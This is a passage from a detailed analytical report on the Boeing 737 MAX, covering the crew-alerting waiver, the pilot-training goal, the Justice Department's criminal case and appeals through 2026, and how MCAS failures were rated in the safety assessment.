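The three crashes should have counted against Boeing's argument too. The FAA's current guidance describes a case much like the MAX, in which a complex redesign would make a new model differ from the rest of its family. The manufacturer can then argue that compliance is impractical if the existing fleet has no history of problems with the hazard that the new rule addresses. The 737 had such a history. The FAA published this version of the guidance in 2016, after it had decided on the MAX, but Boeing's submission used some of the same wording, so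 the test had probably not changed much.

Under the guidance, manufacturers should also count the cost of accidents that compliance would avoid. By January 2020 the two MAX crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion. Nobody could have included that figure in a 2013 analysis, and better alerts would not necessarily have prevented either crash. But it shows how far a modest estimate of avoided costs can fall below the actual costs.

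### Familiar cockpits or better alerts

Boeing also had a safety argument for the exception. About 6,400 older 737s were flying, and Boeing expected them to outnumber the MAX until around 2030. Many pilots would fly both, and a pilot who uses two warning systems in the same week may confuse them in an emergency. An FAA safety engineer who spoke anonymously to The Seattle Times called the case against forcing a full upgrade "not a totally invalid argument".

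Boeing's evidence for this was mainly the service record, in which crews trained on the old system almost always flew safely with it. But the argument depends on how often crews would make mistakes when switching between old and new cockpits, which that record cannot measure. Each derivative approved with the old system also strengthens the argument, because it adds to the fleet that the next one must match. In 2022 Boeing was using the argument again to keep the MAX 10 like the MAX 8 and MAX 9.

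The crashes, however, are good evidence that the exception left the crews with a distraction that the current rule was written to prevent. On both flights, a faulty angle-of-attack sensor set off several alerts at once, including the stick-shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The stall warning was false, but the pilots had no way to turn it off. One of the clauses that the FAA had struck out would have required a way to do so.

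It is less certain that a compliant cockpit would have prevented the accidents. A clearer display would not have stopped MCAS from pushing the nose down, and some alerts would still have been false because they relied on the same faulty sensor. MITRE argued that a new alerting system would have required simulator training anyway, so Boeing would have had no reason to play down MCAS to avoid that training. By MITRE's reasoning, pilots would then have learned about MCAS, and FAA engineers might have noticed that it depended on a single sensor. MITRE called the exception "a critical link" in the events leading to the accidents. The reasoning is plausible, but each step is a guess about what people would have done.

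### The deadline and the waiver

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which barred the FAA from approving an airliner after 27 December 2022 unless it had a modern crew-alerting system. Legislators allowed two years because they expected the FAA to have approved every MAX model by then. The MAX 7, the smallest of the family, and the MAX 10, the largest, were still awaiting approval as the deadline approached.

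Boeing wanted Congress to exempt both from the rule. Mike Delaney, its chief aerospace safety officer, said he saw no value in changing the 737. Ewbank, by then a former Boeing engineer, and Joe Jacobsen, a former FAA engineer, gave a Senate committee a proposal for meeting the rule with less than a full EICAS. Boeing would still have had to invest heavily, but if they were right that a partial upgrade could comply, it had other options in 2014 besides keeping the old cockpit or copying the 787's.

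Congress changed the law on 29 December 2022, two days after the deadline. The current text, section 44744 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, still requires new airliners to have a system that distinguishes between warnings, cautions and advisories and helps the crew decide what to deal with first. But the requirement does not apply if the manufacturer applied for the aircraft's certificate before 27 December 2020, as Boeing had for both models.

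In return, Congress required two improvements for the whole MAX family. One is a "synthetic enhanced angle-of-attack system", which adds a third measure of the angle to those from the aircraft's two vanes, so one faulty vane is less likely to set off a string of false alerts. The other is a way for pilots to shut off stall and overspeed warnings. Boeing had already planned both for the MAX 10, at the insistence of European and Canadian regulators. The FAA may also approve equivalent changes, and Boeing must pay for them.

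MITRE had criticized Boeing for patching the old alerting system after each crash, and these changes are also patches. They are better than the earlier ones because the third measure improves the data behind many alerts, whereas each earlier patch addressed a single confusing warning. According to the 2022 assessment, the MAX 10 would still not fully comply with the rule after these changes.

Congress tied the deadlines to the approval of the MAX 10. One year after that approval, the FAA must stop issuing airworthiness certificates for newly built MAXs that lack the improvements. Two years later, nobody may operate a MAX without them. So no deadline applied to the hundreds of aircraft already flying until the FAA approved a different model, which took almost four more years.

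### The MAX 7 and MAX 10

The FAA approved the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026, again with an amended type certificate. In its announcement, the FAA (2026) said it had required updates to the flight-control software and the crew-alerting system and a redesigned engine anti-ice system, but it did not specify the alerting changes. According to Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026), published that June, the new angle-of-attack system would debut on the MAX 10, so the FAA presumably approved the MAX 7 without it.

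The FAA then certified the MAX 10, which has the new crew-alerting system, on 20 October 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, called it the first commercial aircraft certified under the full requirements of the 2020 act, although Congress had by then amended the act so that its general alerting requirement did not cover the MAX 10.

| Model | FAA approval | Alerting when approved | Still to add |
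|---|---|---|---|
| MAX 8, MAX 9 | 2017–2018 | Older 737 system, under the 2014 exception | Both improvements |
| MAX 7 | August 2026 | Older system with unspecified updates | Whichever improvements it lacks |
| MAX 10 | October 2026 | Older system with both improvements | Nothing |

From 20 October 2027, new MAXs of every model must therefore have the improvements. Those already in service must have them from 20 October 2029, more than ten years after the second crash. FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025), a notice published before either approval, describes the agency's plan to certify the changes on the MAX 10 first and then on the other models. The agency also planned to check that Boeing sent airlines the instructions in time and that the airlines finished the work before the deadline. Its plan for monitoring airlines covers only aircraft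 registered in the United States.

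## Pilot training as a design target

Boeing opposed a modern alerting system for the MAX partly because of the cost of retraining pilots, and it had the same concern about the aircraft as a whole. It wanted pilots who already flew the 737 NG to move to the MAX without simulator training. Years before the FAA decided what training the MAX needed, Boeing told airlines that their pilots could do so.

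Boeing made separate decisions to add MCAS, to describe it as part of an older system, to leave it out of the manuals, and to resist simulator training. Critics often say that the goal of limiting pilot training gave rise to MCAS, but the evidence that training costs drove Boeing's decisions is strong for only some of them.

### Type ratings and differences training

An airline pilot needs a type rating, which is a qualification to fly one type of aircraft. One rating can cover several models. The 737 NG and the MAX share a rating, so an NG pilot needs only "differences training" on what has changed to fly the MAX. The FAA assigns this training a level from A to E. Staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described the levels that mattered most for the MAX.

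| Level | Differences between the aircraft | How pilots train |
|---|---|---|
| A | Pilots should know about them, but they hardly affect how systems operate | Reading a bulletin or marked pages of a manual, with no test |
| B | Minor differences in procedure | A lecture, video or computer course, followed by an exam or self-test |
| C and D | Between B and E | Increasingly capable training devices |
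| E | Pilots must practise to gain or keep particular skills | A full flight simulator or the aircraft itself |

Accounts of the MAX often call all training above Level B "simulator training", although Levels C and D can involve simpler equipment. Level E normally leads to a separate type rating, as AIN (2006) reported when the FAA assigned that level to the MU-2, a small turboprop.

A Flight Standardization Board, a panel of FAA specialists, sets the level. According to the FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025), the board also decides which type rating an aircraft belongs to and the minimum training its pilots need. The manufacturer proposes a level, and the board tests the proposal with pilots. For the MAX, the board worked under the FAA's Seattle Aircraft Evaluation Group, which is separate from the engineers who certify designs. The evaluators could therefore miss a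 design change that the engineers knew about.

The choice of training level matters most to an airline that flies both models, because it may want a pilot to fly an NG in the morning and a MAX in the afternoon. Pilots can take a Level B course on a computer, but a simulator trains only one crew at a time. In January 2020 there were 34 full-motion MAX simulators in the world. American Airlines had one for its 4,200 737 pilots, and Southwest had three for nearly 10,000. With two pilots per three-hour session and six sessions a day, American would need 350 days to train everyone, using the simulator for nothing else.

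The shortage was worse when the MAX entered service. Boeing's simulator supplier, TRU Simulation + Training, announced the delivery of its first full MAX simulator in November 2017, about six months after the aircraft's first passenger flight.

### The Level B objective

Boeing aimed for no more than 16 hours of Level B training. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the House committee staff that this was "a design objective". In September 2013 Mark Forkner, the Boeing technical pilot who dealt with the FAA's training evaluators, listed Level B among the programme's "ground rules".

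Boeing was soon selling the aircraft on this basis. In March 2014 it showed Ethiopian Airlines slides that promised training limited to Level B, with a small note that this was pending certification. That July it announced in a press release, without any such note, that NG pilots would not need a simulator course. The FAA did not decide what training to require until two years later.

In a December 2011 contract with Southwest, the first US airline to fly the MAX, Boeing agreed to pay the airline $1 million for every MAX delivered if pilots could not fly the NG and the MAX interchangeably. Boeing had not yet applied for certification. If the FAA required simulator training or more than 10 hours of training, Boeing would also reimburse Southwest's direct training costs beyond 10 hours.

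The House committee staff calculated that a simulator requirement would have cost Boeing nearly $400 million under this contract. That is probably too high, because the figure seems to include 115 aircraft that Southwest had an option to buy but had not ordered. Without them, the maximum is about $280 million. A simulator requirement also might not have triggered the $1 million payments, because pilots might still have flown both models interchangeably after training. But even $280 million is almost a tenth of what the analyst Richard Aboulafia expected Boeing to spend developing the aircraft.

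Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, said they knew little about the contract and did not think Forkner had been involved in negotiating it. Leverkuhn acknowledged that missing the target would have delayed the aircraft's entry into service and required Boeing to compensate airlines.

Forkner evidently felt the pressure. In December 2014 he wrote that he would get the blame if Boeing lost Level B. Two months later he warned Leverkuhn and Teal that anything higher would be "unrecoverable" for some early customers because they could not get simulators. In November 2015 he said that a simulator requirement for a single system, which alerts pilots when the aircraft banks too far, would be "a planet-killer for the MAX".

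The FAA's evaluators initially disagreed with Boeing. In May 2015 the Seattle group listed six new or changed systems that might need more than Level B training, including one that changed how the aircraft controlled its lift and another that altered its attitude on landing. They thought both would require training in a full flight simulator. They also complained that Boeing had spent three years arguing that it could not meet the latest certification rules because doing so would affect pilot training.

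MCAS was not on the list. Boeing had described it as an addition to an existing function, and it had less power over the aircraft then than it did later.

In August 2016, after flight tests, the board provisionally approved Level B. The FAA believed Boeing had resolved its concerns about the six systems. It estimated that pilots could finish the approved computer course in about two hours, far less than the 16 Boeing had allowed for. The following month, Boeing gave Forkner's team an award for its part in developing the training.

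### Why MCAS existed

The handling rules required Boeing to correct the light feel of the MAX's control column, and they would have applied even if the plane had had its own type rating and a long simulator course. Boeing first considered vortex generators, which are small metal vanes on the wing. When these did not solve the problem, it chose software.

In July 2014, Forkner and a colleague presented slides telling Southwest that MCAS was required for certification and that it made the MAX handle like the 737-800. That similarity helped Boeing's case for Level B training, so critics reasonably infer that Boeing also saw MCAS as useful for limiting pilot training.

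The documents do not show that Boeing chose MCAS to avoid pilot training, and one of them suggests otherwise. In May 2013 Teal sent senior staff a list of 14 unresolved issues, one of which was keeping training within Level B. Among the threats to that goal, he included a change to the autopilot that adding MCAS had made necessary. In his later interview he did not recall MCAS ever being a concern for training, but his email suggests that it initially made the training target harder to reach.

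### Why Boeing called it part of speed trim

The evidence is much stronger on how Boeing described MCAS. The 737 already had a Speed Trim System, which also moves the horizontal stabilizer automatically. On 21 May 2013 Boeing employees opened an item about the name "MCAS" in an internal compliance database. They wrote that every "new buzzword" cost Boeing and its customers money through changes to manuals, training and maintenance. They proposed looking into dropping the name and treating the function as "revised speed trim".

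According to an email of 7 June, the group decided to keep using the name MCAS inside the company but describe it to outsiders as an addition to speed trim. The employees feared that if Boeing emphasized that MCAS was new, there might be "greater certification and training impact". One of Boeing's authorized representatives agreed to the plan.

Boeing disputes the House committee staff's reading of these records. In September 2020 it told the committee that its employees had repeatedly disclosed MCAS by name to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers, and described it as new. It also pointed out that the team's manager had decided to keep the name. The staff accepted that Boeing did not hide the existence of MCAS, that MCAS was technically part of the speed trim system, and that no senior executives attended the meeting. But they replied that the manager seemed to have accepted the whole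 plan, including what to tell outsiders.

The record therefore proves the motive of the employees who wrote it, but not that everyone who later called MCAS an extension of speed trim was following their plan, since the description was accurate, though incomplete. The description's effect on the FAA is also partly an inference. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA engineers had not examined MCAS closely because Boeing had presented it as a modification of speed trim that would rarely operate. They might have looked harder at a function labelled as new, but nobody can know what they would have found.

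### The missing light and the missing manual pages

Boeing considered giving MCAS its own warning light, and a design memo from November 2012 includes a mock-up. John Hamilton, a senior Boeing engineer, later told Congress that Boeing dropped the light because the existing speed trim warning light covered the same function. In May 2014 employees were still discussing how to alert pilots to a failure, and one meeting summary includes the question of what a crew would do with the information.

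None of these records gives training as the reason for dropping the light. Critics infer that reason because the manual would have had to explain a new light. The light would not have directly warned the crews in the two accidents, because Boeing designed it to show that MCAS had failed to activate, and on those flights MCAS activated when it should not have. The main benefit of the light would have been that pilots learned MCAS existed.

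On 30 March 2016 Forkner emailed the FAA to ask that Boeing be allowed to remove MCAS from the flight crew operations manual and the training material. He assured an FAA official that pilots would not notice the system and that it operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". That description was already out of date, because a few hours before he sent the email the programme's leaders had approved a redesign that let MCAS operate at lower speeds. The FAA agreed to the removal. In January 2017 Forkner also asked the agency to take MCAS out of the training tables that list the differences between the NG and the MAX.

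The House committee staff found no evidence of whether Forkner knew about the redesign when he wrote the email. Leverkuhn and Teal thought someone should have told him but were not certain that anyone had. His purpose can therefore only be inferred. The 2013 database entry listed changes to manuals as a cost to avoid, so training costs probably played a part in the request.

Boeing gave a different reason for leaving MCAS out of the manuals. Dennis Muilenburg, then its chief executive, told Congress in October 2019 that the company did not want to burden pilots with more information than was useful. Manuals have to leave things out, and Boeing could reasonably omit a system that pilots would never notice. But MCAS could move the stabilizer repeatedly, and Indonesian investigators noted that a crew unaware of it might mistake its movements for those of speed trim. In January 2019, three months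 after the Lion Air crash, Boeing was still defending the omission to the FAA. By October, Hamilton was promising to add MCAS to the manuals because pilots wanted to know more.

### Why Boeing resisted simulator training

Boeing's records leave little doubt that money was a large part of the reason. In the Southwest contract, the sales material and Forkner's warnings, Boeing treated a simulator requirement as a commercial problem. In December 2017 Forkner boasted to a colleague that he saved Boeing "a sick amount of $$$$" by talking airlines out of extra training.

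The goal also influenced what pilots learned. In July 2014 Forkner and a colleague were writing checklists for the training manual, one of which involved a technique for trimming the aircraft, or adjusting it so that the pilot doesn't have to keep pushing or pulling on the controls. Forkner wanted the approach least likely to jeopardize Level B, and he wanted to "sell" the technique as a basic skill that came naturally to pilots. His colleague feared that this was no longer true of younger pilots and those who relied heavily on automation. Forkner replied that his colleague was probably right, but that the Level B requirement had limited their options.

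This exchange is better evidence of harm from the training goal than the more colorful messages. Two people responsible for the manual doubted an assumption about pilots but kept it because of that goal. They were not discussing MCAS, however, so the exchange does not show that anyone at Boeing knowingly withheld training for an MCAS failure.

The House committee staff argue that the goal of avoiding simulator training also kept safety equipment off the aircraft. They cite internal emails from 2013 about synthetic airspeed, a calculated speed used to check the sensors. Boeing left it out partly because of cost and partly because it might have led to such training. It is uncertain whether synthetic airspeed would have helped either crew.

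### Airlines that asked for simulators

Airlines and foreign regulators could still require more training than the FAA did, but Boeing discouraged them from doing so. In March 2017, after a customer asked about training costs, Forkner told a sales director to hold firm that the MAX needed no simulator training. He wrote of a simulator requirement that Boeing "will not allow that to happen", and said the company would confront any regulator that tried to impose one.

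In June 2017 an airline was considering a three-hour simulator session for its new MAX pilots. Forkner told the airline that it had no reason to require the session and that doing so would burden its operations. Once the engines were running, he wrote, the only procedural difference from the NG was that the landing gear handle no longer had an "off" position. The approved training also treated the two planes' procedures as nearly identical. But his description of the procedures did not indicate that the MAX had a new system that could push its nose down, and the airline dropped the simulator session.

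Boeing blacked out the airline's name in the emails it released. But in a message to a colleague the same week, Forkner complained that Lion Air might need a simulator to fly the MAX, perhaps because of "their own stupidity". The airline may have been Lion Air or an affiliate such as Malindo Air, the first airline to fly the MAX.

A simulator session in 2017 might not have saved Flight 610, because Boeing had removed MCAS from the manuals and instructors had no reason to practise its failure. The simulators also had faults. In February 2018 a Boeing employee counted 180 reported faults in the one near London's Gatwick airport, though Boeing later said that all its MAX simulators worked effectively. Still, three hours in a simulator would have given pilots some chance to encounter unfamiliar behavior on the ground, and some reason to ask about it.

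Leverkuhn and Teal said they had not known that Forkner was pressing airlines this way, and neither of them supervised him. Boeing apologized for the messages in January 2020. The House committee staff blamed management for making clear how much the training target mattered, and the award to Forkner's team supports that view.

On 7 January 2020 Boeing reversed its position and recommended simulator training for every MAX pilot before the aircraft returned to service. It cited changes to the aircraft and recent test results. The New York Times reported that pilots in those tests had not used the right emergency procedures.

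### The case for common cockpits

Leverkuhn and Teal maintained that the training objective was about safety. A pilot might fly an NG from Houston to Kansas City and then a MAX to Detroit, Leverkuhn said, and should not have to keep remembering which aircraft he was in. If the two aircraft look and handle alike, a habit learned in one will not cause a mistake in the other. Boeing did, however, give up on letting pilots fly the older 737 Classic interchangeably with the NG and the MAX, because it and the FAA considered the differences too large.

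Pilots can benefit from a common design even when they need more than Level B training to move between aircraft. They must fly regularly to stay qualified, and the FAA has let them count recent flights in an Airbus A320 towards this requirement for the larger A330 and A340, because the three handle similarly. In a 2007 Federal Register notice, the agency said it usually allows such credit between related aircraft if the differences do not exceed Level D.

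Teal, by contrast, told the House committee staff that a demand for more training would have meant Boeing had failed to make a safe aircraft. If more training is a sign of a defect, a manufacturer has a reason to play down differences between models, even when it sincerely believes in common cockpits.

The argument is also weakest for a system like MCAS, which made the MAX feel like an NG only while it worked properly. When MCAS malfunctioned, pilots faced behavior that flying the NG had not prepared them for. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force who studies how people work with automation, told the committee that pilots should have experienced MCAS and its failures in a simulator. Common cockpits probably do reduce everyday errors, which is a reason to make aircraft alike, but it doesn't justify leaving pilots untrained on the parts that differ.

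Under the law Congress passed after the crashes, the FAA's training evaluation boards must now include airline pilots with varying levels of experience from both US and foreign carriers, according to Flying's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations*. This makes a board more likely to notice when an ordinary crew struggles. It helps less if the manufacturer hasn't told the board about a system, because nobody will think to test it.

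### The criminal case

The US Justice Department based its criminal case on what Boeing had told the training evaluators. In January 2021 it charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about changes to MCAS. Key FAA staff did not know about those changes when the agency set pilot training requirements, according to McGraw Hill's *U.S. Appeals Court Refuses to Reopen Boeing 737 Max Criminal Case* (2026).

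The department filed a deferred prosecution agreement on the same day as the charge. Boeing admitted responsibility for the deception described in the charge, and prosecutors agreed to drop the case after three years if the company kept to the terms. The department separately prosecuted Forkner, the only individual it charged over the MAX, and a federal jury in Fort Worth acquitted him in March 2022.

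Prosecutors had negotiated the agreement without consulting the families of the people who died. In February 2020 the Justice Department had told a representative of some families that Boeing was not under criminal investigation, a statement it later attributed to a miscommunication. The families sued under the Crime Victims' Rights Act. In October 2022 Judge Reed O'Connor ruled that those killed were crime victims, according to the department's case page, *United States v. Boeing Company*. Under the act, this means the alleged offence directly and proximately harmed them, so O'Connor had linked the deception to the deaths, though without a trial. He later found that the department had violated the families' right to be consulted but that he had no power to change the agreement.

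On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement's three-year term expired, a panel covering an unused exit came off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, as a lawyer for the families recounted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. That May the department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. The two sides then negotiated a plea deal, which O'Connor rejected.

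In May 2025 Boeing and the Justice Department signed a non-prosecution agreement instead. Boeing would pay or invest $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for families and safety improvements, and the department would ask the court to dismiss the charge. Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing could choose its own compliance consultant and would not have an independent monitor. Prosecutors argued that a jury might acquit the company at trial. Forkner's acquittal gives that argument some support, but Boeing, unlike Forkner, had already admitted responsibility.

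O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. He said the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability" to keep the flying public safe, but that he had no authority to reject it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Families disagreed about the deal. The San Mateo Daily Journal's *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court* reports that Boeing's lawyer, Paul Clement, told the appeals court more than 60 families supported it and dozens more did not oppose it.

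The families who objected lost their appeal on 31 March 2026. In the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), three judges held that the challenge to the 2021 agreement no longer mattered, because Boeing's breach had released the Justice Department from it. They also held that the department had consulted the families adequately in 2025, and that the Crime Victims' Rights Act gave the court no power to review the dismissal itself. Their background summary attributed the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes to MCAS. It leaves out the faulty sensor readings and the software's design, though the judges were not deciding what caused the crashes.

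The families asked the full court to reconsider in April, arguing that the decision gave companies a loophole (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*). The court refused in May (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). The families could then appeal only to the Supreme Court, and no later ruling appears to have revived the case by December 2026. The department can still refile the charge if Boeing breaks the 2025 agreement.

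## The MCAS software and how its failure was rated

Boeing could argue that pilots did not need to know about MCAS partly because it had rated an MCAS failure as only moderately serious. The rating also determined how closely Boeing had to analyze the system and whether one sensor was enough to run it. Boeing based the rating on the assumption that pilots would respond quickly and correctly, although one of its test pilots had failed to do so in a simulator in 2012.

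### How MCAS worked

Pilots raise or lower an airliner's nose with the control column, which moves the elevator, a hinged surface at the back of the horizontal stabilizer. The stabilizer also tilts, more slowly, to trim the aircraft. If the stabilizer moves too far out of position, the elevator cannot make up for it, and the nose may not rise even when a pilot pulls the column all the way back.

The version of MCAS that the FAA certified in 2017 was software in the flight control computers. It worked as follows, according to the FAA and the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019):

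1. MCAS could act only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps (wing surfaces that pilots extend for takeoff and landing) fully retracted.
2. It read the angle of attack from one of the two sensors and compared it with a threshold that varied with the aircraft's speed.
3. If the angle was above the threshold, MCAS tilted the stabilizer to push the nose down, at 0.27 degrees per second. The distance depended on the speed and the angle, up to a maximum of 2.5 degrees at low speeds.
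4. Once the angle fell back below the threshold, MCAS returned the stabilizer to where it had been.

A full MCAS command therefore lasted just over nine seconds. When MCAS worked properly, a pilot pulling hard through a tight turn would feel the column grow heavier, as the rules require. After the turn, MCAS would reverse its command.

Pilots could stop MCAS in two ways. They could use the normal trim switches on the control wheel to halt or reverse the stabilizer's movement. But this also reset MCAS, which began a new command if the angle-of-attack reading was still too high five seconds after the pilot released the switches. Pilots could also flip a pair of cutout switches between the two seats. These disconnected the stabilizer's electric motor, which stopped MCAS permanently, but the pilots then had to trim by turning a wheel by hand.

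Pilots naturally pull back on the column when the nose falls, but this did not stop MCAS. The 737 has a switch that interrupts automatic nose-down trim when the pilot pulls back. MCAS had to bypass this switch because Boeing had designed MCAS for maneuvers in which the pilot is pulling back.

Each MCAS command also moved the stabilizer by a set amount regardless of its current position, so several commands in a row could move it further than the elevator could counter.

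### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

Boeing originally designed MCAS for one situation, a high-speed "wind-up turn", in which a test pilot steadily tightens a turn to show how the aircraft handles. MCAS acted only when both the angle of attack and the g-force (the load that pushes people into their seats in a hard turn) were high.

In early 2016 Boeing's test pilots found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, and in March the programme's leaders approved extending MCAS to cover this. The stabilizer has less effect at low speed, so MCAS had to move it further. An aircraft that slows gradually towards a stall doesn't build up much g-force, so it no longer made sense to require high g-force before MCAS activated.

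| | First design | Design certified in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds | High only | High and low |
| Signals needed | High angle of attack and high g-force | High angle of attack |
| Maximum stabilizer movement per command | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

Removing the g-force condition mattered as much as the larger stabilizer movement, which has had more attention. In the first design, a broken angle-of-attack sensor could not have activated MCAS in ordinary flight because the g-force would have been too low, but after the condition was removed, a single false reading could activate it.

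Boeing had already built an MCAS with more safeguards for the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker. According to staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, that version used at least two angle-of-attack sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation and had limited power to push the nose down. Pilots could also turn it off by pulling back on the column. Boeing's engineers therefore knew how to build these protections when they designed the MAX.

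### Hazard classes

To certify an aircraft system, a manufacturer lists the ways it could fail and rates how severely each failure would affect the aircraft and the people in it. This rating, called the hazard class, determines how rare the failure must be. The customary limits in US and European guidance, given as average probability per flight hour, are as follows.

| Hazard class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
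|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Reduced control or redundancy, or a significant increase in workload | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

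A fleet of a thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year accumulates 3 million flight hours annually. At the limits in the table, the fleet could have 30 major failures a year, one hazardous failure about every three years, and one catastrophic failure about every 333 years.

The class also determines how the manufacturer must examine the failure. Hazardous and catastrophic failures require both a failure modes and effects analysis, which works out what happens if each component breaks, and a fault tree, which works back from the dangerous event to everything that could cause it. The Indonesian accident report, in an extract published by the aviation site AirInsight, noted that neither was required for a major failure.

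FAA guidance also requires that no single component's failure be able to cause a catastrophic failure, however reliable the component is.

Boeing rated unintended MCAS activation as major in the normal range of flight, and as hazardous during a wind-up turn.

### How one sensor passed

A simple calculation shows what the rating allowed. Suppose an angle-of-attack sensor gives a false high reading once in a million flight hours. This figure is invented, but the method is standard.

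| If the failure is | One sensor | Two sensors that must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Acceptable, with a tenfold margin | Acceptable |
| Hazardous | Ten times too likely | Acceptable |
| Catastrophic | A thousand times too likely, and barred as a single failure | Acceptable if the sensors fail independently |

With two sensors, both would have to give similar false readings at the same time. If their failures were independent, the chance of both failing in the same hour would be one in a million times one in a million, or one in a trillion. The real chance would be higher, because ice or a repeated maintenance mistake could affect both sensors, but it could be nearly a thousand times higher and still be below one in a billion.

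Boeing rated a failure during a wind-up turn as hazardous, and on these figures a single sensor is too unreliable for that rating too. But an analyst can take into account that airliners hardly ever make such turns. If an aircraft spent one hour in a thousand in them, the chance of a false reading during one would be one in a billion, well within the limit. Aircraft spend nearly all their time in normal flight, so the "major" rating for normal flight mattered most.

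Birds and airport equipment can hit angle-of-attack sensors. The House committee staff cite Bloomberg's count of at least 140 cases of sensor damage on US aircraft since the early 1990s, and CNN's count of 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that failed or needed work. Neither count can be turned into a failure rate without the number of hours flown. The sensors may well have been reliable enough to meet the standard for a failure rated "major". But the example's fleet of a thousand aircraft would still have three false readings a year, which is tolerable only if pilots handle every one.

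In December 2015 one of Boeing's authorized representatives asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, or whether something checked the reading. It was vulnerable, because nothing checked the reading. A higher rating for an MCAS failure would have forced Boeing to answer the question in a formal analysis, and a catastrophic rating would have forced it to change the design. The MAX already had two sensors, so this would have been mainly a software change.

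### The argument for "major"

Boeing told the NTSB what it had assumed about pilots when it rated MCAS failures. Its reasoning, including one premise that it left unstated, was roughly this:

1. Pilots will notice that the stabilizer is moving when it shouldn't, because the trim wheel beside them turns, the nose drops and the column gets heavier.
2. They can keep control with the column or the trim switches, without exceptional skill or strength.
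3. They will act almost at once, within about four seconds.
4. If the movement continues, they will recognize a "runaway stabilizer" and carry out the procedure they have memorized for it, which includes using the cutout switches.
5. They will have no other fault to deal with at the same time.

If all of this is true, the worst result of an MCAS failure is a few seconds of hard work for the crew, and "major" is a fair rating.

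Sources differ on how much time Boeing allowed for pilots to respond. The House committee staff give four seconds, while the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports the Indonesian investigators' figure of three. The longer figure probably includes a second for noticing the problem.

Boeing made the same assumptions for all its aircraft, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. In its guide to flight testing, the FAA told manufacturers to assume that pilots would immediately trim away heavy control forces. But the House committee staff quote a Joint Authorities Technical Review finding that no studies appeared to support the FAA's guidance on how quickly pilots react. The FAA therefore shares responsibility for the third premise.

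The fourth premise is reasonable for the failure that the procedure was written for, in which the stabilizer motor runs continuously. MCAS instead stopped after nine seconds at most, or as soon as a pilot touched the trim switches, and started again five seconds later, so a pilot could easily think the problem had gone away. Pilots could also mistake the movement for speed trim. The new version of the checklist that the FAA approved in 2020 covered stabilizer movement that was continuous or "not appropriate for flight conditions".

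The fifth premise was the weakest, because Boeing never tested it. To see how pilots would cope, Boeing made the stabilizer in a flight simulator move as MCAS would move it, but did not simulate what might cause the movement. A false angle-of-attack reading also corrupts the airspeed and altitude displays and sets off the stick-shaker, so a real crew would face a stall warning and messages that their instruments disagreed, as well as the moving stabilizer.

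FAA guidance did not excuse this omission. It let manufacturers assume a correct crew response only if, among other conditions, they had designed the controls and warnings to minimize crew errors. The system safety regulation also required them to analyze the warnings a crew would receive.

### The test pilot who took ten seconds

Boeing had evidence against the third premise from the start. On 1 November 2012 an engineer emailed two test pilots about recent simulator sessions in which the stabilizer ran away during a wind-up turn. One pilot, working with a colleague, dealt with it in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds to reach for the cutout switch and found the result "catastrophic" because he could not stop the aircraft from going too fast.

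The engineer asked whether to rate the failure as hazardous, assuming that pilots who had been trained on MCAS or knew about it would respond quickly enough, or to "step up to catastrophic" and assume that some would not. Boeing rated it hazardous. The company recorded the slow reaction in six versions of an internal design document between 2015 and 2018, and described a four-second reaction as typical.

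This test is strong evidence against relying on a four-second response. Test pilots are more practised than most airline crews at handling failures, and this one had no false stall warning to distract him. In the certified version of MCAS, the stabilizer would have moved about 1.1 degrees after four seconds and the full 2.5 degrees after ten. The test does not show that Boeing foresaw the accidents, since it involved two pilots, an early version of MCAS and a high-speed maneuver that airline passengers never experience.

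In the engineer's question, the lower rating also depended partly on what pilots knew. In 2016 Boeing got MCAS removed from the pilots' manual, and nobody seems to have checked whether the rating still made sense. Teal, the chief project engineer, told House committee staff that he learned of the ten-second result only while preparing for his interview with them in 2020.

### What the NTSB recommended

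The NTSB published its findings in September 2019, while both accident investigations were still under way. It concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots' responses. On both accident flights, and on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the crews did not react as Boeing had assumed.

The previous flight landed safely after its captain used the cutout switches. In November 2018, the FAA took this as a sign that an average crew could cope. But the captain used the switches only after several MCAS commands, then turned the motor back on and had to switch it off again. That crew's success shows that recovery was possible, but not that crews would reliably manage it within seconds.

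The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the agency to require Boeing to reassess the MAX, taking into account every alert that might accompany a failure, and to make the necessary changes to the design, procedures or training. It also asked the FAA to have the same done for all other US-certified airliners and to notify foreign regulators.

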